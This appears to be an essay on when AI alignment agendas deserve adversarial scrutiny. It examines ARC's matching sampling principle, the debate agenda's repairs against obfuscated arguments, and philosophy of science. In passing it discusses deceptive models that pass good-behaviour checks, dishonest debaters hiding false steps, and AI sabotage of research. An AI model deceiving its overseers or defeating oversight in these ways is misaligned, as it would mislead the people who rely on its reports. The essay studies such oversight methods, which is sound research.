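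Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The reasons they appeared together lie in American history, so an explanation of the network has to take the pairing as given. But it must not also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, because a deceptive model would do that too. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

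Matolcsi also worried about how a search for explanations would divide its compute. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception. He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and said his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%.

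One of ARC's researchers first replied that the team could aim for a more limited theory of explanations, one good enough to apply to neural networks. After Matolcsi pressed him, he agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to handle the unexplained facts. He still thought the problems would be easier to solve if the theory of explanations came first, but he had moved towards Matolcsi's view and now wanted ARC to work on both in parallel to some extent.

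### Competing with random samples

In 2025, ARC adopted a much more definite goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025). The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This is very slow for rare events. For example, if a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 1 in 10¹⁸, and a researcher would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate it by counting. If she knew what the three conditions were and that they were independent, she could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in all.

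ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some method can estimate the network's average output from its internal numbers and a short explanation of its structure. Given the same computing time, this method should be at least as accurate as sampling.

ARC's first formal version was precise enough to expose a flaw that a less precise one would have hidden. The "explanation" could contain the right answer, and the method could copy it out. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, c, which works like a randomly chosen question. A short explanation can't list the answers to every possible question, so it has to describe the network in a way that helps with all of them.

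In the repaired version, M is the type of network, θ is its internal numbers, and x is a random input. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² times as long as running it once, and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. G has to be at least as accurate in about the same time.

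The third condition, that G be "mechanistic", is looser. It means roughly that G computes its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. Suppose G has an explanation that suggests an average output of zero, and it then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. G should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would estimate it as 1. This is because G has no structural reason to predict a 1 for any other input. ARC concedes that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but considers its opinions about what counts firm enough to guide research.

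In another version of the principle, a computer must also be able to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. Without this requirement, the explanation might exist but be useless because finding it would take too long.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a plain-language guide by an outsider, welcomes the attempt to set a clear goal. Earlier goals for interpretability research included "complete reverse-engineering", which had no agreed way to measure how close anyone had come.

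### What the new goal produced

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reported ARC's first large result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The networks were untrained, and their internal numbers were random. The method starts with the averages of the inputs and the correlations among two or more of them, then calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn.

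They proved that for networks of fixed depth and width n, the method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof applies only at high accuracy and for a certain class of activation functions, the functions each neuron applies to its input. In experiments with a more common activation function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

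The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the basic method in 2022. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC found the details that made the method accurate only because it had started trying to beat sampling. This is ARC's own account, but it suggests that a precise target can help the people building a scheme as much as those trying to break it.

ARC then opened the problem to outsiders in a contest with at least $100,000 in total prizes for the later rounds. Entrants receive a random network and must estimate its average output within a compute limit. ARC's methods get worse as networks get deeper, so it raised the depth from 8 hidden layers in the warm-up to 32 in the next round. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best ones to be mechanistic. If sampling kept winning, that would count against ARC. The organisers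 planned to allow large rule changes in the warm-up, smaller ones in the next round and none in the last.

The best warm-up entries combined ARC's method with small networks that had learned to improve its estimates. It isn't clear whether such a hybrid is mechanistic, because a network that learns from examples relies on new cases resembling those examples. "Mechanistic" is the one term ARC has not defined, so whether a disputed result counts could depend on how that word is interpreted.

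### How much of the agenda can be broken?

Christiano called ARC's agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return to lead the organisation. He lists two assumptions. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a "significant probability" that it will find out within six to twelve months.

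A year in which no failure shows up would be only weak evidence that ARC's agenda will succeed. Suppose "significant" means 50%. Out of 100 agendas like ARC's, 10 would succeed and 90 would fail, and 45 of the failures would show up within the year. Of the remaining 55, 10 would succeed, so the chance of success would have risen from 10% to only about 18%.

The matching sampling principle, that a good estimator exists for every kind of network, is also harder to refute than Christiano's phrase suggests. A critic would have to prove that some kind of network has none, and a hundred failed attempts to find one would not prove that. In practice, ARC can fail at something narrower, which is finding good estimators for trained networks that use an acceptable amount of compute. Christiano does say what would count as failure here, since ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as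 well as training does. He also admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and says that "it's obvious that we're not done yet" because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what "explain" means.

Christiano has also ruled out an excuse for failure that worried Matolcsi. ARC used to think it might treat some facts about pure computation as having no explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. In 2026 Christiano told Matolcsi that ARC no longer believes this, and that only facts about data from the outside world may remain unexplained. ARC should be able to work out from a chess program's network how much less likely the program is to win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing many games. If ARC fails on a purely computational problem like this, it can't attribute the failure to unexplained facts about outside data.

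Other parts of the plan are much less definite. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center goes through them one by one in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026.

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 | Would a hard attack settle much? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behaviour from its internal numbers | Proofs and experiments for random networks | Yes, for random networks |
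| Turning what a network learns in training into advice for the estimator | Ideas about compression, but no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | Not yet, though ARC would regard continued failure as a "huge red flag" |
| Dealing with real-world inputs | A set of limited technical questions, mostly untouched | For some of the questions |
| Deciding what behaviour to reward | Several candidates, and very little recent work | No |
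| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No well-defined conjecture | No |

ARC once expected significant progress within six months on the checking that was later called anomaly detection. Years later, the same researcher could not begin to explain how it would work, and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. The forecast never clearly failed because, although it had a date, nobody had specified what would count as progress.

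ARC could therefore switch one part of its agenda to adversarial scrutiny and leave the rest under exploratory scrutiny. The contest comes close to this, but ARC pays entrants to improve on its methods rather than to show that the approach is hopeless.

### Was the critique of 2025 too early?

Matolcsi's posts were premature as an attempt to show that the agenda would fail. He could not state the plan he was attacking to ARC's satisfaction, and ARC's 2026 overview points out that the posts appeared before much of what is now central to the agenda. His estimate of about 0% may turn out to be right, but his arguments in 2025 mostly showed that ARC had no answers yet, which couldn't justify so much confidence.

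As a set of questions, Matolcsi's critique was on time or even a little late. He had been trying to write up the obstacles for more than a year, and the questions would have been just as useful in 2024. A year after Matolcsi published them, Christiano could answer several one by one. Christiano said ARC had dropped the idea that a search for explanations must divide its effort between important and unimportant facts about the network, though the problem remains for facts about the outside world. The critique may not have caused these changes, because ARC was already working on small, purely computational tasks when Matolcsi left. It did no visible harm, since ARC kept the agenda and told its readers about the critique.

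By the end of 2025, ARC had a formal claim and its first results on random networks, so trying hard to break that part would have been worthwhile from then on.

### When the critics have to write the claim

Critics don't always have to wait for an agenda's defenders to make it precise. The natural abstractions agenda, developed mainly by John Wentworth in a long series of informal posts, is based on the idea that many different minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because of how information is spread through the world. If so, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system.

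When Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the agenda in 2023, they had to collect and separate its claims and write out proofs of several of its theorems before they could show where the theorems fell short of what the agenda needed. They also criticised its imprecision and lack of experiments. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell later developed a more exact notion, "natural latents", with theorems that still hold when their conditions are met only approximately. This dealt with part of the criticism, but experiments are needed to find out whether real minds and AI systems use such concepts.

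The critics spent much of their effort writing a statement that the agenda's supporters could have written themselves, and they risked refuting something Wentworth didn't believe. Critics could save effort by writing a one-page version of the claim, giving the supporters a month to correct it, and then trying to refute the corrected version.

### Agendas that stay vague

If critics must hold off on adversarial scrutiny until a proposal is precise, a group might seem to have a good reason to stay vague. It could collect grants for years and tell every critic that the idea was still developing.

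Serious attempts to break a proposal have to wait until it is precise, but anyone can ask in the first week what the claim is and what would count as failure. Asking this is already a form of criticism. Psychologists discovered how weak many of their theories were when they had to write down a prediction on a form. A funder could attach similar questions to a grant and ask them again at each renewal. If the answers don't improve, the funder can stop paying without having to show that the idea is false.

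A funder would have to choose the deadline for a testable claim carefully. ARC took about three years to get from the ELK prizes to the matching sampling principle. A one-year deadline would have ended that work before it produced such a claim, though nobody knows yet whether that would have been a loss.

Pressure to be precise can also push a group towards a claim that is easy to test but has little to do with its purpose. Matolcsi feared that ARC's work on small computational tasks would avoid the questions that worried him most, and a random network, which has learned nothing, is even further from a deceptive AI. ARC's answer is that trained networks have all the mess of random ones plus learned structure, so a method that can't handle random networks will fail on trained ones too. This is plausible, but it only shows that success on random networks is necessary. A critic of ARC's agenda,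 and not just its algorithm, should ask for an equally precise claim about what happens when training begins.

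## Second signal: how the agenda responds to objections

A group that states a precise claim will soon hear objections to it, and it will usually repair its scheme rather than drop it. ARC repaired its matching sampling principle when it noticed that the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. Repairs can improve a scheme, but a group can also patch a hopeless one for years, and each patch may look reasonable by itself. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these cases apart.

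### Hard core and protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos was trying to improve on Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should reject it once one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos objected that good scientists often don't behave like this. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, even though they had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit it.

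Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of extra assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The belt included assumptions about the planets' positions and masses, and about how telescopes worked. An alignment agenda's shared hypothesis is roughly its hard core, and each candidate scheme adds a different belt.

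Lakatos used to give his students an imaginary example. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, calculates the unknown planet's position, and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope finds nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, calculates the cloud's position, and has a satellite sent to look for it. If the satellite finds no cloud, he can blame its instruments. He never considers giving up Newton's laws.

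Each of the astronomer's repairs predicts something people had no earlier reason to look for, even if making such repairs may sound like an excuse for never admitting a mistake. Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts more than the last and at least some of the new predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its repairs only accommodate known facts, or if its new predictions keep failing.

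Lakatos's 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* gives an example of each. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and came up with an explanation after it took place in Russia instead.

Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar later relaxed the requirement that a prediction be new. A fact that is already known can also count in a programme's favour, as long as the programme was not designed to explain it. Einstein's theory gets credit for Mercury's orbit under this rule, because he devised it to solve other problems.

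### Why young programmes get time

Lakatos thought that "one must treat budding programmes leniently" because they can take decades to produce their first successes. Nearly every great theory also had known counterexamples from the start, so a scientist who dropped theories at the first refutation would have dropped nearly all of them. Newton's theory of gravity could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries later.

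Early versions are also often wrong on purpose. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun, which broke his own third law of motion. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them all a size, and let them pull on one another. He knew that the first versions were false and roughly what would replace them, so refuting one would have taught him nothing. ARC's random networks could be such a first version. That defence is more convincing if a group can list its next few versions in advance, as Newton probably could have, than if every difficulty surprises it.

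Leniency can take up decades of work, as another of Lakatos's examples shows. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure chemical elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, but Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and developed better ways of purifying chemicals. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation, and he and many others gave it up. Ernest Rutherford's school vindicated much of it about fifty years later by showing that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. These atoms behave identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical method would have separated them.

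Lakatos held that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. That may be true for science as a whole, but it doesn't make Stas foolish, because the missing idea came from a distant field and another twenty years of chemical purification would not have supplied it.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend's *Consolations for the Specialist* points out that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, since what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any time limit is open to the complaint that Lakatos had made about Popper: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Any version of the standard that requires people to stop will therefore sometimes make them stop too soon.

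Lakatos replied in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. In his view, a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but she must not deny its poor record or deceive herself about the risk. He added that journals should refuse to publish most papers from such programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them.

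The addition weakens Lakatos's reply. A scientist without money or journals can't do much with her freedom to continue, and the programme may die before it can recover. If editors and funders ignore the verdict, it is hard to see what the verdict is for. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini (2013) invents a dialogue based on the two men's writings, in which Feyerabend compares the honest supporter of a failing programme to a thief whom the police praise for admitting his thefts. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing the full answer he had planned, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the dilemma an open problem.

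The dilemma matters less for the switch, because the switch is a decision to attack a scheme, not to abandon it. Suppose the chemical plant group agrees to bring in its outsiders after two years, and the reporter is then a month away from a breakthrough. The group loses some time and perhaps some confidence, but it can carry on with the reporter afterwards. Any date it chooses will be arbitrary, as Feyerabend says, but an arbitrary date is tolerable when a mistake sets the group back only three months. This holds only if the group's funders understand the difference between attacking a scheme and abandoning it. If they withdraw their money as soon as the outsiders find a leak, attacking the scheme amounts to abandoning it, and Feyerabend's objection applies in full.

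### Pursuit and acceptance

Larry Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance explains how a group can lose an argument with its critics and still be right to continue its work. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) write that acceptance depends on evidence and pursuit depends on promise. Someone who pursues a theory states it more exactly, applies it to new areas, works out its consequences and tests them.

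Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer write in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that people deciding whether to accept a theory care about what it fails to explain. People deciding whether to pursue it care more about whether it explains things its rivals can't and whether it gives researchers a way to proceed.

Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, reports Laudan's rule that pursuing a research tradition is rational if it is solving problems faster than any of its rivals. Under this rule, a young tradition can be worth pursuing even if an older one has solved far more problems in total. Von Eckardt criticised the rule, paying particular attention to the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule would be hard to apply to alignment because researchers don't agree on which problems anyone has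 solved.

The hidden leak in the chemical plant matters for acceptance, because it gives the owner an excellent reason to keep her inspectors. But it doesn't determine whether the group should continue. That depends on whether anyone has a good idea for making imitation harder to learn than honesty. The outsiders' attack can't settle this, because their bonus is for finding failures, not for judging the group's ideas. A scheme can also have the opposite problem, for example if nobody has found a counterexample but the group has been out of ideas for a year. Red-teaming would miss this, but a colleague who asks every few months what the group plans to try next would notice it.

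### Continental drift

The best-known case of a community apparently confusing the two questions is geologists' response to continental drift. In 1912, the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. This explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and why the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic. But Wegener had no good account of what could move a continent. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak.

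Most geologists rejected continental drift. Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* that little more than half a century ago the theory was still only a working hypothesis, and that few scientists thought it deserved attention.

In *Rationality and Irrationality in the History of Continental Drift* (2012), Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber asked whether the theory of continental drift had been worth pursuing in its early decades, which is a different question from whether geologists should have believed it. They concluded that it had been, and that geologists were not justified in dismissing it as unworthy of further work.

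Their conclusion fits what happened to the main objection. The lack of an adequate force was a good reason not to accept drift, but it was a problem that researchers could work on. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents along. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the rocks of the sea floor showed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and most geologists soon changed their minds. Fano and Macchia point out that the theory they adopted, plate tectonics, is quite different from Wegener's. He thought that continents ploughed through the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics they ride on plates that include it. Jeffreys was right about Wegener's scheme, but his objection was not a good reason to stop working on the drift agenda.

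The case shows that an agenda can be worth pursuing despite a sound and serious objection, but we can't tell from one famous success how often this happens.

### Expected benefit against cost

Duerr and Fischer take up an idea of the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought scientists should choose hypotheses somewhat as investors choose where to put their money. The expected benefit of a project depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely each one is. A project is worth pursuing if this benefit compares well with the time, effort and money it requires. Two projects are easy to compare if they differ only in expected benefit or only in the resources they need. Most real choices involve differences in both, and Duerr and Fischer leave these to well-informed scientists, who consider such things as explanatory power and coherence and aren't expected to produce a number.

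An attack on a precise scheme can be useful almost regardless of its outcome if the attackers are good, because the group would learn something from either a counterexample or three months of failing to find one. Physicists were in a similar position before 2012, when they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

This approach also partly answers Feyerabend. A group only needs to compare the next repair with the best alternative use of the same months, not to know how long the programme deserves in total. The comparison changes as the repairs get less interesting. After five failed penalties for imitation, the group may reasonably expect more from three months of outside attack than from a sixth penalty.

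A funder has to compare whole sets of projects. In an example from Šešelja and colleagues, one of the most promising theories, judged individually, would use up the entire budget. Two others, one of them slightly less promising, could share the same money and might be the better choice together. An alignment funder could similarly prefer two small agendas to one large one, even if critics had found no new fault in the large one.

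### Four signs

Lakatos's distinction suggests four things that someone outside a group could check.

| Question | A progressive answer in the chemical plant | A degenerating answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the repair predict anything new? | With the penalty for imitation, the reporter should also mention faults that no inspector has ever found, and it does | The group adds the hidden leak to the training questions and predicts nothing else |
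| Does the repair handle more than the case that prompted it? | Training with broken pressure gauges also stops the reporter from copying broken thermometers | The reporter stops copying the gauges and starts copying the thermometers |
| Do the same objections keep coming back? | Critics have moved on to problems that nobody had listed | Every new reader asks about the inspectors, and the group still has no answer |
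| Do new schemes fall to old counterexamples? | The group's third reporter finds the leak that the first two missed | The third reporter misses it too |

To check these signs, a reader needs a dated record of each objection and repair, with a note written before each test of what the group expected the repair to do. Without that note, a group can easily come to believe that it predicted whatever happened. Following Zahar, the reader should also credit a repair for fixing an old failure that it was not designed to fix.

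Two of the signs can mislead. An objection may keep coming back because new critics haven't read the answer, so only unanswered objections should count. A new prediction is weak evidence for an agenda if it would probably have come true even if the agenda's core claim were false. For example, the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders kept improving, but partly random versions later scored almost as well.

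A group whose repairs keep leading to successful predictions is still learning from exploratory work and has some reason to continue. If three repairs in a row have covered only the cases that prompted them, the group is learning very little, and it should ask people who want the scheme to fail whether the flaw is fatal. The threshold of three is a guess, and a group whose experiments take a year each might prefer two.

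### The record of AI safety via debate

The debate agenda has left an unusually clear public record of objections and repairs. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and learn by trying to win, while a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The three researchers hoped that people could judge debates about questions they could never answer by themselves, because an honest debater can direct the judge to the weakest point in a dishonest case. The agenda's hard core is the claim that, in such a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

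In the chemical plant, one system might claim that a valve is leaking and point to a drop in pressure. Its opponent blames a pump. The first system then points to the log, which shows that the pump was off all day. The judge can check this by reading one line of the log, without understanding the plant.

The 2018 paper supported this idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks a single written proof can settle problems in a class called NP. If the judge instead watches a debate between perfect players, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. The paper also reported a small experiment in which a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

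Beth Barnes, Christiano and others then organised debates between people at OpenAI, and described the results in 2020. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using a vague term and changing its meaning later. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. If the opponent has changed the term's meaning, the copy's answers will not match the opponent's. This repair was progressive, at least in theory, because it also extended the class of problems that an ideal debate could settle to NEXP, which is at least as large as PSPACE.

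The same project uncovered a harder problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the false one. Suppose the debate is about whether an enormous number is prime. A quick test can show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw will be fooled, and one who rejects all such arguments will also reject long arguments that are sound.

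The 2018 result was still correct, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano had no fix. The agenda's own supporters found the problem and published it, which counts in the agenda's favour.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. This response was only partly progressive. The theorem was new and covered much more than the case of the prime number, but it applied only to questions that the honest debater can answer by a long calculation whose steps people could check. A system that reaches its answer by something more like intuition may have no such calculation to show. Two years later, the same researchers wrote that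 existing ways of breaking a debate into smaller questions still suffered from obfuscated arguments, a counterexample that was already known before the 2023 paper.

Their next repair, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), dealt with that counterexample directly. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to find which one is false. The prover can then challenge any estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

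Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 small claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. One is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which, so the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99% and the prover can't expect to gain by challenging an estimate. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the main claim no longer looks established.

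But an honest prover with 100 true claims could get the same 37%. The guarantee therefore requires honest provers to have stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the estimates are slightly wrong. An argument with several independent lines of support may be stable, but a long chain of steps that must all hold is not.

By Lakatos's definition, this repair was progressive in theory because it handled the old counterexample for a whole class of arguments and stated a new assumption that others can examine. It was not yet progressive in practice, because the paper offered proofs but no experiments with trained models. A sceptic could also call the stability requirement a convenient way to exclude the hard cases. Whether that is fair depends on how many safety-relevant questions have stable arguments, which the theorem can't show.

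Christiano, one of debate's inventors, raised a broader doubt in the 2021 ELK report, which he wrote with Cotra and Xu. The report considers using AI systems to help people understand what a model knows, but argues that training may find knowledge that no human style of reasoning would reach. Better rules for debate would not obviously help with that, and a repair that assumes a model can break its knowledge into smaller claims leaves the objection largely unanswered.

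Experiments have given the agenda's core mixed support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60% without one. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, who might have been told to argue for the wrong answer. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. An honest debater can often just quote the relevant passage in those tasks, so they are a weak test of obfuscated arguments.

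A month before the prover-estimator paper, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument for trusting the system has four parts: it has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest once in use, and its work can tolerate a few errors. The sketch gave critics specific claims to challenge, though it didn't repair the agenda or predict anything new. The theorems about debate support mainly the second part, so a critic could accept every theorem and still reject the safety case.

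Most of this record is progressive. The problem with vague terms led to a more powerful form of debate, and the problem of obfuscated arguments led to two new theorems. On this signal alone, the agenda's supporters have earned more time. But their latest repair depends on an assumption that is now precise enough to attack. Critics could usefully take questions from real safety research and try to show that the honest arguments about them are not stable.

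### Who keeps the score?

Progress and decline are much easier to recognise afterwards. Lakatos admitted that experiments are often called "crucial" only decades later, and his own school made an embarrassing mistake. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by people's environments were a degenerating programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that verdict lasted until 1987, when James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations of the same populations for heredity to be the reason, and the environmental programme overtook its hereditarian rival.

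Urbach was at least judging other people's work. Researchers who judge their own repairs have more reason to be generous, and in a small field there may be few others who understand them. Irving co-authored the original debate proposal, both later theorems and the safety-case sketch. He and his colleagues have been open about the limits of each, but it was still mostly the agenda's supporters who decided whether a repair had dealt with an objection. Even neutral judges could disagree. Lakatos conceded that people may differ over whether a fact is new and that there must be a way to appeal.

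A group can make its record more trustworthy by asking whoever raised an objection whether the repair answers it, and publishing the reply. In the chemical plant, the two outsiders would decide whether to cross the hidden leak off the list, rather than the people who designed the penalty. The outsiders could be too harsh, particularly if they still hoped for a bonus, so the group should pay them a separate flat fee for this judgement, whatever they decide.

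## Third signal: other work is about to depend on it

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant announces in March that she will lay off her inspectors in September and rely on the reporter instead. Until September, a flaw in the reporter would mostly waste the group's time. After that, it could let a leak go unnoticed, and the owner would need months to hire and train new inspectors. The outsiders should attack the reporter in the spring, even if the group's repairs have been going well.

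Engineers in several fields examine a design just before the next commitment that would be hard to undo.

### Design reviews at NASA

At NASA, a design must pass scheduled reviews before work that depends on it may start. NASA's systems engineering requirements (2023) place the preliminary design review before detailed design and the critical design review before full-scale fabrication. According to guidelines from NASA's Goddard centre, many reviews serve as gateways at key decision points.

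Each review has entrance criteria, which NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* defines as the activities and products a project must complete before the review can begin. The review also has success criteria, which the design must meet before the project continues.

| | Preliminary design review | Critical design review |
|---|---|---|
| What follows | Detailed design | Fabrication, assembly, integration and testing |
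| Some entrance criteria | A preliminary design with evidence that it meets the requirements, or waivers; a list of potential single-point failures | A detailed design with the same evidence; action items from earlier reviews resolved, or a plan to resolve them |
| Some success criteria | Any new technology is ready enough, or a viable backup exists; open items have a plan and a schedule | The design should meet its requirements with adequate margins; the testing approach is comprehensive |

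The technical team, the project manager and the head of the review agree on the success criteria beforehand, so nobody can redefine success after seeing the result. A project can pass with open questions if it has a plan for them, and even with immature technology if it has a backup. The plant's owner could provide a backup by keeping a few inspectors.

NASA's reviews are a better guide to when adversarial scrutiny should start than to how to do it. Many of the criteria concern whether a plan or analysis is complete, and none rewards the board for showing that a design fails. A board could therefore approve a design without anyone having looked for its worst flaw.

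### Threat modelling at Microsoft

Software engineers at Microsoft look for such flaws by imagining an attacker. This practice, called threat modelling, is part of the company's Security Development Lifecycle, its set of practices for building secure software. Microsoft tells developers that the design phase isn't complete without it. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) reports that the company has had documented methods since 1999 and that they have been effective at finding design flaws, though this is an insider's judgement, since he worked there.

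Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists five steps, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains in more detail how to carry them out. The group at the chemical plant could follow them like this:

1. **Define what needs protecting.** The team writes down what the system is for, who uses it and what would happen if it failed. At the plant, the owner needs to find out about every leak.
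2. **Draw a diagram.** It shows how data moves between the parts of the system, and marks the "trust boundaries" between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The inspectors' answers cross such a boundary when they enter the training data.
3. **Identify threats.** The team goes through the diagram and asks what an attacker could do at each point. A checklist called STRIDE covers false identities, tampering, denying one's actions, leaks of information, crashing or overloading the system, and gaining unauthorised privileges.
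4. **Choose remedies.** The team records each threat, rates its severity and creates a task for dealing with it.
5. **Check the remedies.** Testers find out whether they work.

Microsoft recommends at least two hours for a threat modelling meeting. Making sure everyone understands the design usually takes the first hour. The participants should include the system's engineers, security specialists, people who are good at testing software, and product owners who can weigh the risks against business goals.

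The checklist helps beginners, but Microsoft warns that it can miss design flaws that a team will catch only by thinking like an attacker. The team also has to question its own assumptions, such as that every user who logs in means well. At the plant, someone would have to write "we assume that the inspectors are right" and ask what happens if they aren't.

A group can hold this meeting before it has built anything, and it takes two hours, compared with the outsiders' three months. Microsoft argues that adding security during design is much cheaper than adding it later, although the evidence on the cost of late fixes is mixed. The meeting can't replace the outsiders, because many of the people in it designed the system.

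### Patching TLS after release

The clearest comparison between attacking early and attacking late comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. When a browser connects to a bank, it and the bank's server begin with a "handshake", in which they agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. They then encrypt everything they send with those keys. Netscape released the forerunner of TLS in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took it over and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008.

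*An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) describes the development of these versions as a cycle of "design, release, break, patch". For example, Daniel Bleichenbacher found in 1998 that an attacker could work out the secret behind a session's keys by sending the server one altered encrypted message after another and noting which ones it reported as having the wrong format. In TLS 1.0, servers were supposed to continue with a random secret instead of reporting the error.

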